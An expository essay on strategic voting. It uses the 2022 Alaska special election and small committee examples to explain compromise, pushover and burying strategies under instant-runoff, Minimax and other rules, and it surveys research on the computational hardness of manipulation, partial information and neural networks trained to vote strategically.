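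A second survey in late July had similar results. According to Must Read Alaska's *New poll shows Nick Begich beats Democrat Mary Peltola*, Begich had 29.6% and Palin had 29.4%. Begich would beat Peltola 54.7% to 45.3%, but Palin would lose to her 49% to 51%. Moore gave Palin a 15% chance of winning the election.

It was much harder to tell which Republican would reach the final. The polls had Begich ahead by less than their margin of error of about three points. Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022* shows that Palin had led him by 27.0% to 19.1% in the crowded June primary.

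Consider a voter who prefers Palin to Begich and Begich to Peltola. If Peltola is sure to reach the final, this voter's first choice matters only when the two Republicans are almost level. What it does then depends on how each of them would fare against Peltola:

| In a final against Peltola | Result if she ranks Palin first | Result if she ranks Begich first |
|---|---|---|
| Only Begich would win | Peltola | Begich |
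| Both would win | Palin | Begich |
| Only Palin would win | Palin | Peltola |
| Neither would win | Peltola | Peltola |

Compromising helps her in the first row and hurts her in the second and third. The third and fourth rows were unlikely on the July figures, since Begich was well ahead of Peltola. To compare the first two rows, she could use Moore's 15% chance of a Palin win. To win, Palin had to finish ahead of Begich and then beat Peltola. If Palin had about an even chance of finishing ahead of Begich, her chance of then beating Peltola was about 30%.

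Let the voter's utility be 10 for Palin, u for Begich and 0 for Peltola. Ranking Begich first is then the better choice if

0.7 × u > 0.3 × (10 − u),

which means that u is more than 3. The numbers are rough, but a Palin supporter who mainly wanted a Republican to win had enough information to see that she should put Begich first.

She could easily have missed this. If she had read that Palin was trailing, she might have concluded that an honest ballot was safe because it would soon pass to Begich. It would have if the polls were right, but then putting Begich first would have done her no harm either. Putting him first was the better choice if the polls were slightly wrong about the first round, as they turned out to be.

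The same three candidates met again in November, joined by a Libertarian. Begich told Bloomberg Government, in *Palin's Bid for Congress Hinges on Voters Liking Her Second-Best*, that the best chance of winning the seat back was for Alaskans to rank him first and Palin second. That would have been good advice in August, but Clelland found that by November Peltola would have beaten either Republican head-to-head.

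### Helping a weak opponent to survive

Under instant-runoff voting, a voter can also misreport her preferences by ranking a weak candidate first, so that her favourite faces that candidate in the final round instead of a stronger one.

Suppose seventeen people are choosing a city. Seven, including Ines, rank the cities Athens, Berlin, Cairo. Five rank them Berlin, Athens, Cairo, and five rank them Cairo, Berlin, Athens. If two cities tie for last place, the one later in the alphabet is eliminated. With honest ballots, Berlin and Cairo tie for last, so Cairo is eliminated. Its five votes transfer to Berlin, which beats Athens ten to seven.

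If Ines instead puts her last choice, Cairo, at the top of her ballot, Cairo and Athens have six first-place votes each and Berlin has five. Berlin is eliminated, its supporters' votes go to Athens, and Athens, her first choice, wins by eleven to six.

The other six Athens supporters have the same reason to do this, and too much help for Cairo is dangerous:

| Athens supporters who rank Cairo first | Goes out first | Final | Winner |
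|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cairo | Berlin 10, Athens 7 | Berlin |
| 1 | Berlin | Athens 11, Cairo 6 | Athens |
| 2 | Berlin | Athens 10, Cairo 7 | Athens |
| 3 | Athens | Berlin 9, Cairo 8 | Berlin |
| 4 or more | None needed | – | Cairo, by a majority in the first round |

The Athens supporters can overshoot by moving so many ballots to Cairo that Athens is eliminated or Cairo wins. A ballot that ranks Cairo first also counts for Cairo as long as Cairo is in the race. In a runoff with two separate votes, Ines could vote for Cairo in the first round and Athens in the second, but she cannot change an instant-runoff ballot between rounds.

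Peltola needed a weak opponent in the final round. Graham-Squire and McCune consider what would have happened if 6,000 of the voters who ranked only Palin had switched to Peltola. Palin would have been eliminated first, with 52,973 votes, and Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. An outcome like this, in which gaining support makes a winning candidate lose, is known as a *monotonicity paradox*.

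A Peltola supporter who trusted the late-July poll might therefore have considered ranking Palin first. In that poll, Palin needed another 0.2% of the vote to overtake Begich, but she trailed Peltola by only two points in the final round. Each ballot switched from Peltola to Palin would have cut that lead by two votes, so Palin would have won if more than about 1% of voters had switched. At the actual turnout, the plan would have worked only with between about 400 and 1,800 participants, and the poll's margin of error was equivalent to about 5,500 votes.

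Peltola's supporters had nothing to gain from this plan, because Palin finished ahead of Begich without their help. If 2,621 of them had followed it and ranked Palin first, Palin would have won the final round by 88,647 votes to 88,645. Most Peltola supporters who ranked a second candidate would then have gotten their last choice instead of their first.

### Can arithmetic protect an election?

With many candidates, a strategic voter may need to keep one weak candidate in the race for the first few rounds and a different one for the next few. Each time, saving a candidate from elimination changes which ballots transfer and to whom. Perhaps a voting rule could be safe from strategic voting in practice if finding the right insincere ballot took too much calculation.

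John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed this in 1989. As Conitzer and Walsh describe their model, one voter knows the rule and all the other ballots, and wants to know whether any ballot of hers would elect a particular candidate, say Athens. Bartholdi and his colleagues found a simple procedure that works for many rules, including plurality and the Borda count:

1. Rank Athens first.
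2. For the next place, look for a candidate who can go there without stopping Athens from winning.
3. If there is one, write that candidate in and repeat step 2 for the following place. If there isn't, give up, because no ballot will work.

The procedure fails for instant-runoff voting at the first step. Ines could elect Athens only by ranking Cairo first.

In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that finding a winning ballot under instant-runoff voting is NP-hard. If Ines is given a ballot, she can run the count to check quickly whether it will elect Athens. The class NP consists, roughly, of yes-or-no questions for which one can quickly check a proposed solution when the answer is yes. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, where "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such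 as its square or cube. Many problems in NP have practical importance, but nobody has found a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

One proves that a voting problem is NP-hard by showing how to turn a problem already known to be NP-hard into an election. Conitzer and Walsh give an example with a different rule, under which the city with the fewest last places wins. Three shareholders want Athens to beat Berlin and Cairo, and their ballots count as two, four and six votes because of the shares they hold. Athens already has five last-place votes from other people, so the three can succeed only by giving Berlin and Cairo six each. They can do this if the largest shareholder ranks Berlin last and the other two rank Cairo last. If their ballots counted as two, two and eight votes instead, no equal split would be possible and Athens would lose.

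Deciding whether the group can elect Athens is therefore the same as deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two parts with equal sums. That is easy for three numbers, but sixty numbers can be divided in more than 10¹⁷ ways. When the numbers may be very large, no known method is fast for every list. Any method that could always quickly find how the shareholders should vote would also solve this problem quickly.

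Bartholdi and Orlin's theorem concerns a single voter with one ordinary vote, and the difficulty arises only as the number of candidates grows without limit. Their result started a search for other rules that make manipulation hard to compute. One proposal adds a preliminary round that pairs off the candidates and eliminates the loser of each pair, which often has this effect. Coordination between voters can also make manipulation harder to compute. Under the Borda count, one voter can easily find the best insincere ballot, but working out how two voters can manipulate the result together is NP-hard.

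### Three candidates, six rankings

The theorem is weak protection for real elections because NP-hardness describes only the worst cases. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, any method of finding the right ballot will be slow on some elections, but those may be contrived ones that never occur.

If there are only a few candidates, a voter who knows the other ballots can find the best ranking by trying them all. Alaska's special election had three candidates, so there were six complete rankings. The state's system normally sends four candidates to the general election, which allows 24. A laptop could check all 24 almost instantly, and a person could check six by hand.

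With more candidates, there are better methods than trying every ranking. Conitzer and Walsh describe one, which Conitzer helped to develop, that finds every candidate a single voter could elect under instant-runoff voting. With m candidates, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of voters times 1.62ᵐ:

| Candidates | Complete rankings | 1.62ᵐ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
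| 5 | 120 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 124 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 15,500 |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 240 million |

The values in the last column still grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-hard problem, but they stay manageable for any ballot that a voter would be willing to fill in. They are also only upper limits. When Walsh tested the method in 2010, it could often find a manipulation quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

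So computational difficulty protects very few real elections. Alaskans would have had no trouble with the calculation if they had known the other ballots. Conitzer and Walsh acknowledge that assuming such knowledge is unrealistic. Researchers often defend the assumption by arguing that a problem that is hard with full information is at least as hard with partial information. That is a good defence of the hardness results, but a problem that is easy with full information can still be very difficult for someone who has only a poll.

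### Five candidates in a laboratory

People also vote without computers, and a calculation that takes a laptop a moment may be too much for them. Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, tested this in a series of laboratory elections. Participants had positions on a line from 0 to 20, one person at each point, and chose among five candidates:

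| | Far left | Moderate left | Centrist | Moderate right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 19 |

Four groups of 21 people in Paris voted under instant runoff, with four elections per group. They had already voted eight times under plurality and a two-round system, so they were used to the candidates. At the end, one election was drawn at random, and each participant earned €20 minus the distance between her position and the winner's in that election.

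Under plurality, people learned to vote strategically. By the fourth election, a model in which voters maximise their expected earnings correctly predicted 87% of the votes it could predict, while a model of honest voting predicted 45%. A similar model based on Laslier's leader rule did equally well under approval voting.

For instant-runoff voting, Van der Straeten and colleagues looked at each pair of candidates on each ballot and checked whether the voter had ranked the two honestly. They didn't work out the best strategic ballot because that would have required assumptions about what each voter believed about everyone else's full ranking, and they knew of no published solution for five candidates. Voters ranked about 91% of the pairs honestly, though the figure fell from 96% in the first election to 88% in the third and fourth. The researchers concluded that people vote strategically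 when it is simple and honestly when the calculation is too difficult.

That may be right, but the evidence for the second half is weak. A ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs, so 91% honesty means almost one reversed pair per ballot on average. That average could come from small misreports on most ballots or from a few people reversing their entire rankings.

It is also unclear how much the participants could have gained. The centrist was the Condorcet winner, but lost all sixteen instant-runoff elections to one of the moderates. Suppose everyone votes honestly and the two extreme candidates go out first. Each moderate then has at least eight votes and the centrist at most five. One voter who moves the centrist above a moderate narrows the gap by only two, so the centrist still trails. At that stage, at least, no voter could have gained by misreporting alone.

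de Panafieu and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the difficulty of the calculation can deter people from manipulating. To show that, one would need elections in which a profitable misreport exists and participants have enough information to find it, as in Kube and Puppe's experiment on the Borda count.

### How much can a voter expect to gain?

In a 2024 article, the political scientists Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki instead asked how much a voter who is unsure how others will vote can expect to gain by finding her best ballot. According to their summary for the Journal of Politics blog, *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, they used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents. For each respondent, they compared the expected utility of the best ballot with that of an honest one, under both plurality and instant runoff. They repeated the calculation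 while varying how precise the respondent's beliefs about the result were and how many other voters were strategic.

The average expected gain was about five times higher under plurality when beliefs were fairly precise and few other people voted strategically. The difference was larger when beliefs were vaguer or strategic voting was more common.

Although the average gain from strategic voting was smaller under instant runoff than under plurality, the share of voters who could benefit was higher on average when beliefs were precise and everyone else voted honestly. Together, these results suggest that a typical voter who could benefit under instant runoff stood to gain less than a fifth as much as one who could benefit under plurality.

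These opportunities tended to disappear as beliefs became vaguer or more people voted strategically. The Alaskan ballots suggest why more strategic voting would have this effect. Once 2,582 Palin supporters have put Begich first, he reaches the final round, and the remaining 31,467 in the group can rank Palin first without affecting the result. Under plurality, by contrast, when some of a trailing candidate's supporters desert, the rest often have a stronger reason to follow.

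*The probability of casting a pivotal vote*, published in *Political Analysis*, found in simulations that voters had similar chances of casting a decisive ballot under the two systems, and suggests that opportunities for strategic voting are therefore similar. The simulation result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a decisive ballot can be sincere. If the final between Peltola and Palin had been tied, a Begich supporter who ranked Peltola second could have decided the election with a sincere ballot.

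## Majority-comparison methods: what a voter needs to know

Begich lost Alaska's special election although majorities preferred him to each of his rivals. A majority-comparison method would have elected him. Such a method counts each ranked ballot as a vote in a two-way contest between every pair of candidates, and the results of those contests determine the winner.

A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate head-to-head, so the choice is easy when there is one. The methods differ in how they handle a *cycle*, as when Athens beats Berlin, Berlin beats Cairo and Cairo beats Athens. *Minimax* elects the candidate whose worst defeat has the smallest margin. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) calls this the "smallest worst head-to-head loss".

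Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) describe a newer method, *Split Cycle*, alongside Minimax in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*. Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory in every cycle and elects whoever then has no defeats left. The two methods pick the same winners when there are three candidates and no tied contests, but they can disagree when there are four. Suppose Athens beats Berlin, Berlin beats Cairo and Cairo beats Athens, each by seven votes, and all three beat Dakar by one. Minimax elects Dakar, which loses to every other city but only by one vote, while Split Cycle leaves the other three cities tied.

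Gibbard's theorem applies to both methods once a fixed rule breaks ties. In the typical manipulation, a form of burying, a voter ranks the Condorcet winner below a weaker candidate, hoping that the weaker candidate will beat the Condorcet winner and create a cycle that her favourite can win.

### Same winner, same margins, opposite results

The committee of five uses Minimax, and ties go to Berlin before Athens and to Athens before Cairo. Ines ranks the cities Berlin, Athens, Cairo. Here are two ways her colleagues might vote, with ABC again standing for Athens first, Berlin second and Cairo third:

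| | If Berlin beats Cairo | If Cairo beats Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| The other four ballots | ABC, ABC, CAB, BCA | ACB, ACB, CAB, CBA |
| Athens against Berlin | Athens, 3–2 | Athens, 3–2 |
| Athens against Cairo | Athens, 3–2 | Athens, 3–2 |
| Berlin against Cairo | Berlin, 4–1 | Cairo, 4–1 |
| Winner if Ines is honest | Athens | Athens |
| Athens against Cairo if Ines reports BCA | Cairo, 3–2 | Cairo, 3–2 |
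| Winner if Ines reports BCA | Berlin, on the tie-break | Cairo |

In the left-hand column, burying Athens creates a cycle. Athens and Berlin each have a worst defeat of one vote, while Cairo's is three votes, so Athens and Berlin tie and Ines gets her favourite. In the right-hand column, the same ballot makes Cairo the Condorcet winner, so Ines gets her last choice.

A poll showing Athens ahead of each rival by one vote would fit both elections, so Ines also needs to know how Berlin would do against Cairo. Few polls would report that contest, since both cities lose to Athens.

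If she knows that Berlin beats Cairo and that Athens beats both, she can bury Athens without risk, even without knowing any of the margins. Her false ballot can make Athens lose to Cairo by at most one vote. No defeat among five voters is smaller than that, so Athens still has the smallest worst defeat, or shares it. Cairo comes after Athens in the tie-breaking order, so it can't win, and the winner is either Athens or Berlin.

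The same arithmetic makes Minimax hard for a lone voter to exploit whenever there is a Condorcet winner. She already ranks the candidate she is trying to elect above the Condorcet winner, so she can't reverse that candidate's defeat. She can make the Condorcet winner lose other contests, but only by one vote. At best, her candidate ties for the win and she needs the tie-breaking rule to favor that candidate. With an even number of voters she can't force even a tie, because a Condorcet winner leads every contest by at least two votes and one voter can at most erase a two-vote lead.

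Ines has more opportunities to vote strategically when honest ballots already produce a cycle. Suppose that two of seven voters, including Ines, report BAC, two report ACB and three report CBA. Berlin beats Athens by 5–2, Cairo beats Berlin by 5–2, and Athens beats Cairo by 4–3. Cairo wins because its worst defeat is the smallest. If Ines compromises by reporting ABC, Berlin beats Athens by only 4–3, so Athens ties with Cairo and wins the tie-break. She needs very little information to do this. Cairo is her last choice, so once she knows that an honest ballot elects it, no other ballot can give her a worse result.

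### Misreports that carry no risk

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, turn this kind of reasoning into a definition. Let E be the set of all combinations of the other ballots that fit what the voter knows. Her true ranking is R, and f(R, P) is the winner when she reports R and the others cast the ballots P. A false ranking R′ is a *dominating manipulation* if

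- for every P in E, she likes f(R′, P) at least as much as f(R, P), and
- for at least one P in E, she likes f(R′, P) more.

Such a misreport never hurts the voter, given what she knows, and sometimes helps her. If Ines knows only that Athens leads each rival by one vote, E contains both columns of the table, and burying Athens fails this test. If she also knows that Berlin beats Cairo, E no longer contains the right-hand column, and burying Athens passes.

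With full information, E contains a single combination of ballots, so every profitable misreport is a dominating manipulation and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies unchanged. If the voter knows nothing, E contains every combination, and Conitzer and colleagues report that the Borda count and all methods that elect Condorcet winners then offer no dominating manipulation. For example, Ines's false ballot puts Cairo above Athens. If two of her colleagues report ACB and two report CAB, which she can't rule out, an honest ballot elects Athens and the false one elects Cairo. Every misreport carries this risk, because it reverses some pair of candidates and the other voters may be evenly divided over that pair.

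Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, found a gap in this result when the number of voters is even. Suppose there are four voters, and a rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise elects Ines's *last* choice. This odd rule meets Condorcet's requirement. If Ines honestly ranks the cities ABC, she does better to report ACB. The only change this can make is to elect Berlin instead of Cairo when there is no Condorcet winner, so it never leaves her worse off. To exclude such rules, Reijngoud and Endriss also require that if some candidates lose no contest (they may tie some), the winners are exactly those candidates. Minimax satisfies this, so when there are at least three voters, a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no risk-free misreport under it.

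When a voter has only partial information about the other ballots, whether she can safely manipulate the election depends on what the poll publishes. Reijngoud and Endriss extend the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to any poll that lets a voter calculate the result of each ballot she might cast. If the voting rule has at least three possible winners and no dictator, then in some election a voter who sees such a poll can gain by misreporting her preferences, without risk. Under Minimax, a voter can calculate these results from the head-to-head margins alone, so keeping individual ballots secret does not prevent this manipulation if the committee publishes all the margins.

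Less detailed polls can be enough too. Suppose four people vote, ties go to the city that comes first in the alphabet, and Ines learns only that all three contests are tied. This happens, for example, if two voters rank the cities BAC and two rank them CAB. Athens wins the tie-break. If Ines, whose true ranking is BAC, reports BCA, Athens loses to Cairo, while Berlin and Cairo remain unbeaten, so Berlin wins the tie-break. Ines can be certain that the change will work, and Reijngoud and Endriss show that a similar opportunity exists for every even number of voters from four upwards.

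By contrast, they find that under plurality with more than ten voters, knowing who beats whom head-to-head never gives a voter a risk-free way to misreport her preferences, because she can't tell from those results who has the most first-place votes. Knowing the plurality winner can give her one.

Conitzer and colleagues reach a different conclusion from that last finding because they assume a different kind of poll. They write that a cautious plurality voter has no reason to desert her favourite if she knows only the current winner. Suppose Ines prefers Athens to Cairo and Cairo to Berlin, the committee is voting by plurality, and a poll has Berlin winning. Reijngoud and Endriss assume the poll included her honest answer, so an honest vote gets her Berlin, and she loses nothing by naming Cairo instead. Conitzer and colleagues assume the poll covered only the other four committee members.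 Two of them may have named Berlin and two Athens, in which case her honest vote would elect Athens and deserting Athens would be a mistake.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that limiting information is a promising way to prevent strategic voting, partly because hiding even a little can make dominating manipulations computationally hard to find. Hiding information seems hard to do in a committee whose members talk to each other.

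### When honesty is the best bet

Few people insist on zero risk. A voter might bury a rival if the odds are good, so another approach is to ask whether voting honestly gives her the highest expected utility.

Suppose Ines, with her true ranking of BAC, has no idea how her four colleagues will vote and treats all six rankings as equally likely for each of them. There are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations. Going through them for Minimax, with the tie-breaking order Berlin, Athens, Cairo, gives these results for a false report of BCA:

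| Effect of burying Athens | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Berlin wins instead of Athens | 60 |
| Cairo wins instead of Athens | 84 |
| Cairo wins instead of Berlin | 60 |
| No change | 1,092 |

Burying leaves her worse off on average, whatever utilities she gives the three cities. In 60 cases she moves up from her second choice to her first. In another 60 she falls from her first choice to her last, which is always a larger change in utility. The remaining 84 cases add to the loss.

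Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, studied this standard in general. Honesty must maximise every voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit her ranking, when she expects everyone else to be honest. If voters consider all rankings equally likely, many rules without a dictator meet this requirement. Kim adds that when the candidates look alike beforehand, honesty maximises a voter's expected utility under essentially every efficient rule based on rankings.

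These results depend on the voter's beliefs. Majumdar and Sen also prove that for almost all other beliefs in which voters' rankings are independent of each other, only dictatorships pass. The table suggests why. Burying Athens adds 60 combinations in which Berlin wins and removes 60, so Berlin's chance of winning doesn't change if the two sets are equally likely. If Ines thinks the 60 favourable combinations are even slightly likelier than the 60 unfavourable ones, burying raises that chance. A voter who loves Berlin and barely distinguishes Athens from Cairo should then bury Athens. A slight difference in likelihood wouldn't be enough for a voter with more evenly spaced utilities.

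Real voters nearly always have some idea of which candidates are popular, so the negative half of the theorem is closer to their situation. But it establishes only that some voter with some utilities would gain by misreporting, and the gain may be tiny.

### Obvious manipulations

Both approaches assume a voter who can work through many combinations of ballots. Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, consider a voter who can't do this and knows only which outcomes each of her possible reports could lead to. A profitable misreport is *obvious* if its best possible outcome is better than the best from an honest report, or if its worst is better than the worst from an honest report.

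*Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (Aziz and Lam, 2021) shows that when at least three people vote, no single voter has an obvious manipulation under any method that elects Condorcet winners. Whatever ballot Ines casts, her colleagues can elect any city by all ranking it first, so her best possible outcome is always Berlin and her worst is always Cairo.

Some rules do fail the test. Suppose three people choose among five cities by each striking one off, and the winner is the surviving city that comes first on a fixed list: Dakar, Athens, Berlin, Cairo, Edinburgh. Ines ranks the cities in alphabetical order, so an honest ballot strikes Edinburgh. Her worst possible result is then Dakar, which wins if nobody else strikes it. If she strikes Dakar instead, at least two of the other four cities survive. Edinburgh can't win because it is last on the list, so her worst possible result is Cairo.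 She can work this out without knowing anything about the other two ballots.

But plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting all pass, so the test does little to distinguish the systems people argue about. Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, objects that a rule as open to manipulation as the Borda count shouldn't pass, and that polls give real voters more information than the test allows. In his stronger test, a voter expects the worst outcome that an honest ballot could bring, and the rule fails if a different ballot would prevent that outcome. Plurality and the Borda count both fail, as does Minimax, since in the seven-voter election Ines avoids Cairo by reporting ABC. Ikeda finds that the rule under which each voter strikes one candidate passes if there are at least 2m − 1 voters for m candidates, which means nine voters for five cities. That seems a poor reason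 to adopt it, because a candidate whom most people rank first can lose to one whom nobody ranks first or last.

### What a majority can see

Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, suppose that the members of a group know each other's rankings and can agree on their ballots but know nothing about outsiders. They call a joint misreport obvious if it rules out an outcome that every member likes less than all those still possible, or if it makes possible an outcome that every member likes more than any that honest ballots could produce.

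In a committee of five, two members rank the cities ABC, two rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB. Under Minimax, with ties going to Berlin first, Berlin wins. The two ABC voters and the CAB voter all prefer Athens to Berlin. If all three put Athens first, it wins however the other two vote, but with their honest ballots Berlin can still win.

A different method or tie-breaking rule wouldn't help this committee, because if Athens won, three members would prefer Cairo, and if Cairo won, four would prefer Berlin. Arribillaga and colleagues use cycles like this one to prove that every method that elects Condorcet winners gives some bare majority an obvious manipulation when there are at least three voters and at least three candidates. No group smaller than half the electorate has an obvious manipulation, because the voters outside the group can still elect any candidate.

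The theorem has one exception, which occurs with four voters and three candidates. In that case, the Borda count always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and no group of voters has an obvious manipulation under it.

Each of the three Athens supporters has to trust the other two to keep the agreement, but they don't need to know how the rest of their colleagues will vote.

### How many ballots must she see?

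Committee members often have a simpler kind of partial information. A member has talked to some colleagues and knows how they will vote, but has no idea about the rest. Hartman and colleagues proposed a measure that fits this situation, the number of other ballots she must know to misreport safely. Yoshimura has worked it out for many rules that use only first choices.

His general result is an upper limit on how many other ballots a voter needs to know to vote strategically. It covers any such rule that treats voters alike, elects a unanimous favourite, and keeps the current winner when a voter switches to it. With n voters, there is always some situation in which knowing n/2 other ballots, rounded up, is enough. For a committee of five, that is three of the other four.

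The median rule reaches this limit when n is odd and voters may have any preferences with a single favourite, not just single-peaked ones. Suppose five members are setting a budget by this rule, and Marta wants €60,000 for a conference or, failing that, to spend as little as possible. She knows that three colleagues will name €10,000, €20,000 and €30,000. Whatever the fourth names, she can't get €60,000. If she reports honestly, the budget will be between €20,000 and €30,000. If she reports 0, it will be between €10,000 and €20,000, so she can lie without risk. Suppose instead that she knows only the reports of €10,000 and €20,000. Her other two colleagues might both name €60,000 or more, in which case she would get the conference by reporting honestly and lose it by reporting 0.

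With phantom voters added, the number of other reports a voter must know is one plus the number of phantoms at the bottom of the scale or at the top, whichever is smaller. For three voters, phantoms at 0 and 100 produce the ordinary median, and a voter must know both other reports. With the more proportional phantoms at 33 and 67, knowing one can be enough. So a committee that chooses proportional compromises loses some protection against strategic voting if its members' preferences turn out not to be single-peaked.

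Other measures of manipulability rank the median rule very differently. A measure that considers only which preferences could *ever* give a voter a reason to lie ranks the median among the most manipulable rules of its type. Many voters could gain by lying in some conceivable election, but they would need a lot of information to do so safely.

The measure is limited as a guide to how people vote. Yoshimura proves that every rule of this kind that always elects a majority's first choice, including plurality, reaches the same upper limit. A cautious plurality voter in a constituency would have to know roughly half of the other ballots before she could desert her favourite without any risk. Nobody in Gorton and Denton knew nearly that much, yet many people there probably voted tactically, because a rough poll can make deserting a favourite worth the risk.

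### What neural networks learned to do

To find out how much a voter can expect to gain from strategic voting when information is limited, Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes them until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The researchers used networks of 26 sizes because a task that requires a larger network is presumably harder to learn.

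Each network played one voter in an election with 3 to 6 candidates and 5, 6, 10, 11, 20 or 21 voters. Everyone else was honest. The network received its own voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the honest rankings:

| Information | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Sincere winners | Who wins if everyone is honest |
| Plurality ranking | The order of the candidates by first places |
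| Plurality scores | The number of first places for each candidate |
| Majority matrix | Who beats whom head-to-head |
| Qualitative margin matrix | Who beats whom, and which victories are larger than which |
| Margin matrix | The exact margin of every contest |

The network then chose one of the possible rankings. During training, Holliday and colleagues marked the rankings that would have been best in each election, and the network learned to put as much probability as possible on those.

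They tested eight methods, including plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count, Minimax and Split Cycle. The other three, like Minimax and Split Cycle, elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. *Black's method* uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner. *Nanson's method* repeatedly eliminates the candidates with below-average Borda scores. *Stable Voting* chooses among the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

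They measured the profit from a ballot as

(expected utility of the ballot cast − expected utility of an honest ballot) ÷ (utility of the favourite − utility of the last choice).

A fair lottery settled ties. Suppose Ines gives Berlin 10, Athens 6 and Cairo 0. When Berlin beats Cairo by 4–1, burying Athens produces a tie between Athens and Berlin, which is worth 8 to her instead of 6, a profit of 0.2. When Cairo beats Berlin, burying Athens leaves her with 0 instead of 6, a profit of −0.6. The researchers averaged these profits over about 36,000 elections for a typical network. For comparison, they calculated the average profit of an ideal manipulator, who knows every ballot and always picks the best reply.

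### Which methods gave way

Plurality and especially the Borda count were highly manipulable, even by networks given only who beat whom head-to-head. So was Black's method, presumably because it falls back on the Borda count when no candidate beats all the others. The Borda count was easier to manipulate than Stable Voting, since smaller networks could learn to do it, and manipulating it also gained more.

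Instant-runoff voting resisted manipulation well when the manipulator had only partial information, although the ideal manipulator gained more under it than under some other methods. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable methods overall across the three ways in which Holliday and colleagues generated elections.

The gains from strategic voting depended heavily on how the elections were generated. They were highest when every voter's utilities were random and independent, lower when rankings clustered around a common order, and lowest when voters and candidates had positions on a plane and voters preferred closer candidates. In those spatial elections, even the best networks couldn't gain from strategic voting under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's method.

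One likely reason is that spatial elections usually have a Condorcet winner. When there is one, a lone voter can gain under Minimax only by forcing a tie, and only if the number of voters is odd. If a lottery breaks the tie, she gets at most a share of the benefit. Holliday and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Voting also elects Condorcet winners but didn't resist manipulation in the same way. It was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more manipulable with 10. When the number of voters is even, head-to-head contests can be tied, and a single voter then has more power under Stable Voting than under methods that more often leave candidates tied for the win.

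How instant runoff and Minimax compare depends on what information the network had. Given only the winner under honest ballots, it achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff, but roughly nothing, or a loss, under Minimax and Split Cycle. That fits the two elections in the first table, where knowing that Athens would win did not help Ines decide whether to bury it. When the network was also given who beat whom, it came closer to the ideal manipulator under Minimax and Split Cycle than under instant runoff. Its profit under Minimax and Split Cycle was still small, because even the ideal manipulator had little to gain.

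Voters who knew who beat whom gained surprisingly little from also knowing the exact margins, except under the Borda count and Black's method. Plurality scores, the kind of figure most newspaper polls report, were useful for manipulating plurality and, with three candidates, somewhat useful for manipulating several other methods. With six candidates, they helped only with manipulating plurality and perhaps the Borda count.

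Reijngoud and Endriss proved that knowing who beats whom never gives a plurality voter a risk-free misreport once there are more than ten voters. The networks still learned to gain on average from that information under plurality, though their misreports occasionally left them worse off.

As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more, but manipulation became harder to learn, so the networks achieved a smaller share of the ideal profit. Computational hardness did not guarantee protection against manipulation. Networks learned to manipulate Nanson's method profitably in the two non-spatial kinds of election, even though finding a ballot that elects a given candidate under that method is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow.

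### How far the experiment reaches

The networks had two advantages that no committee member has. Their information was always accurate, and they trained on elections of the same kind as those in the test, typically for about 600 rounds of 512 elections each, so they could learn how the hidden parts of the ballots usually relate to the published ones. Ines may know who beats whom this year, but she hasn't seen enough similar elections to learn that relationship as the networks could.

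In other respects the study may understate the danger. When a network fails to find a profitable strategy, one may still exist, and a different kind of network might find it. Holliday and colleagues used a simple, general-purpose network to avoid favouring one type of information over another, and they leave open how much that choice matters. They also couldn't test elections with more than six candidates, and with six a network already has to choose among 720 rankings.

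The experiment's largest gap is that only one voter was strategic. If Ines can see that burying Athens helps her, so can anyone who shares her ranking, and when others copy her, a vote that would have helped can do harm instead, as happened under the Borda count. Athens's supporters can also respond with strategic votes of their own. The experiment is good evidence that a lone committee member with ordinary information will gain much less from manipulating Minimax or Split Cycle than from manipulating the Borda count, but it doesn't show what would happen if all the members started looking for such opportunities.

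## How often a strategic vote would work: random and real elections

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a rule with three possible winners and no dictator has at least one manipulable profile, but it does not determine how many. In a small committee such as Ines and her four colleagues, who vote by plurality and break ties in the order Berlin, Athens, Cairo, at least one member can gain by misreporting in 1,800 of the 7,776 profiles.

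In all 1,800 cases, the first-choice votes split two, two and one. With any other split, no voter whose first choice lost can change the result alone. Even with this split, a voter who can change the winner gains only if she prefers the new one. For example, if Athens and Berlin have two votes each, Berlin wins on the tie-break. The one Cairo supporter could make Athens win by voting for it, but that helps her only if Athens is her second choice.

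### From a count to a probability

To turn the count into a probability, we need to assume how likely each profile is. The most common assumption is *impartial culture*, under which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Every profile is then equally likely, so some member could gain in 23% of the committee's elections.

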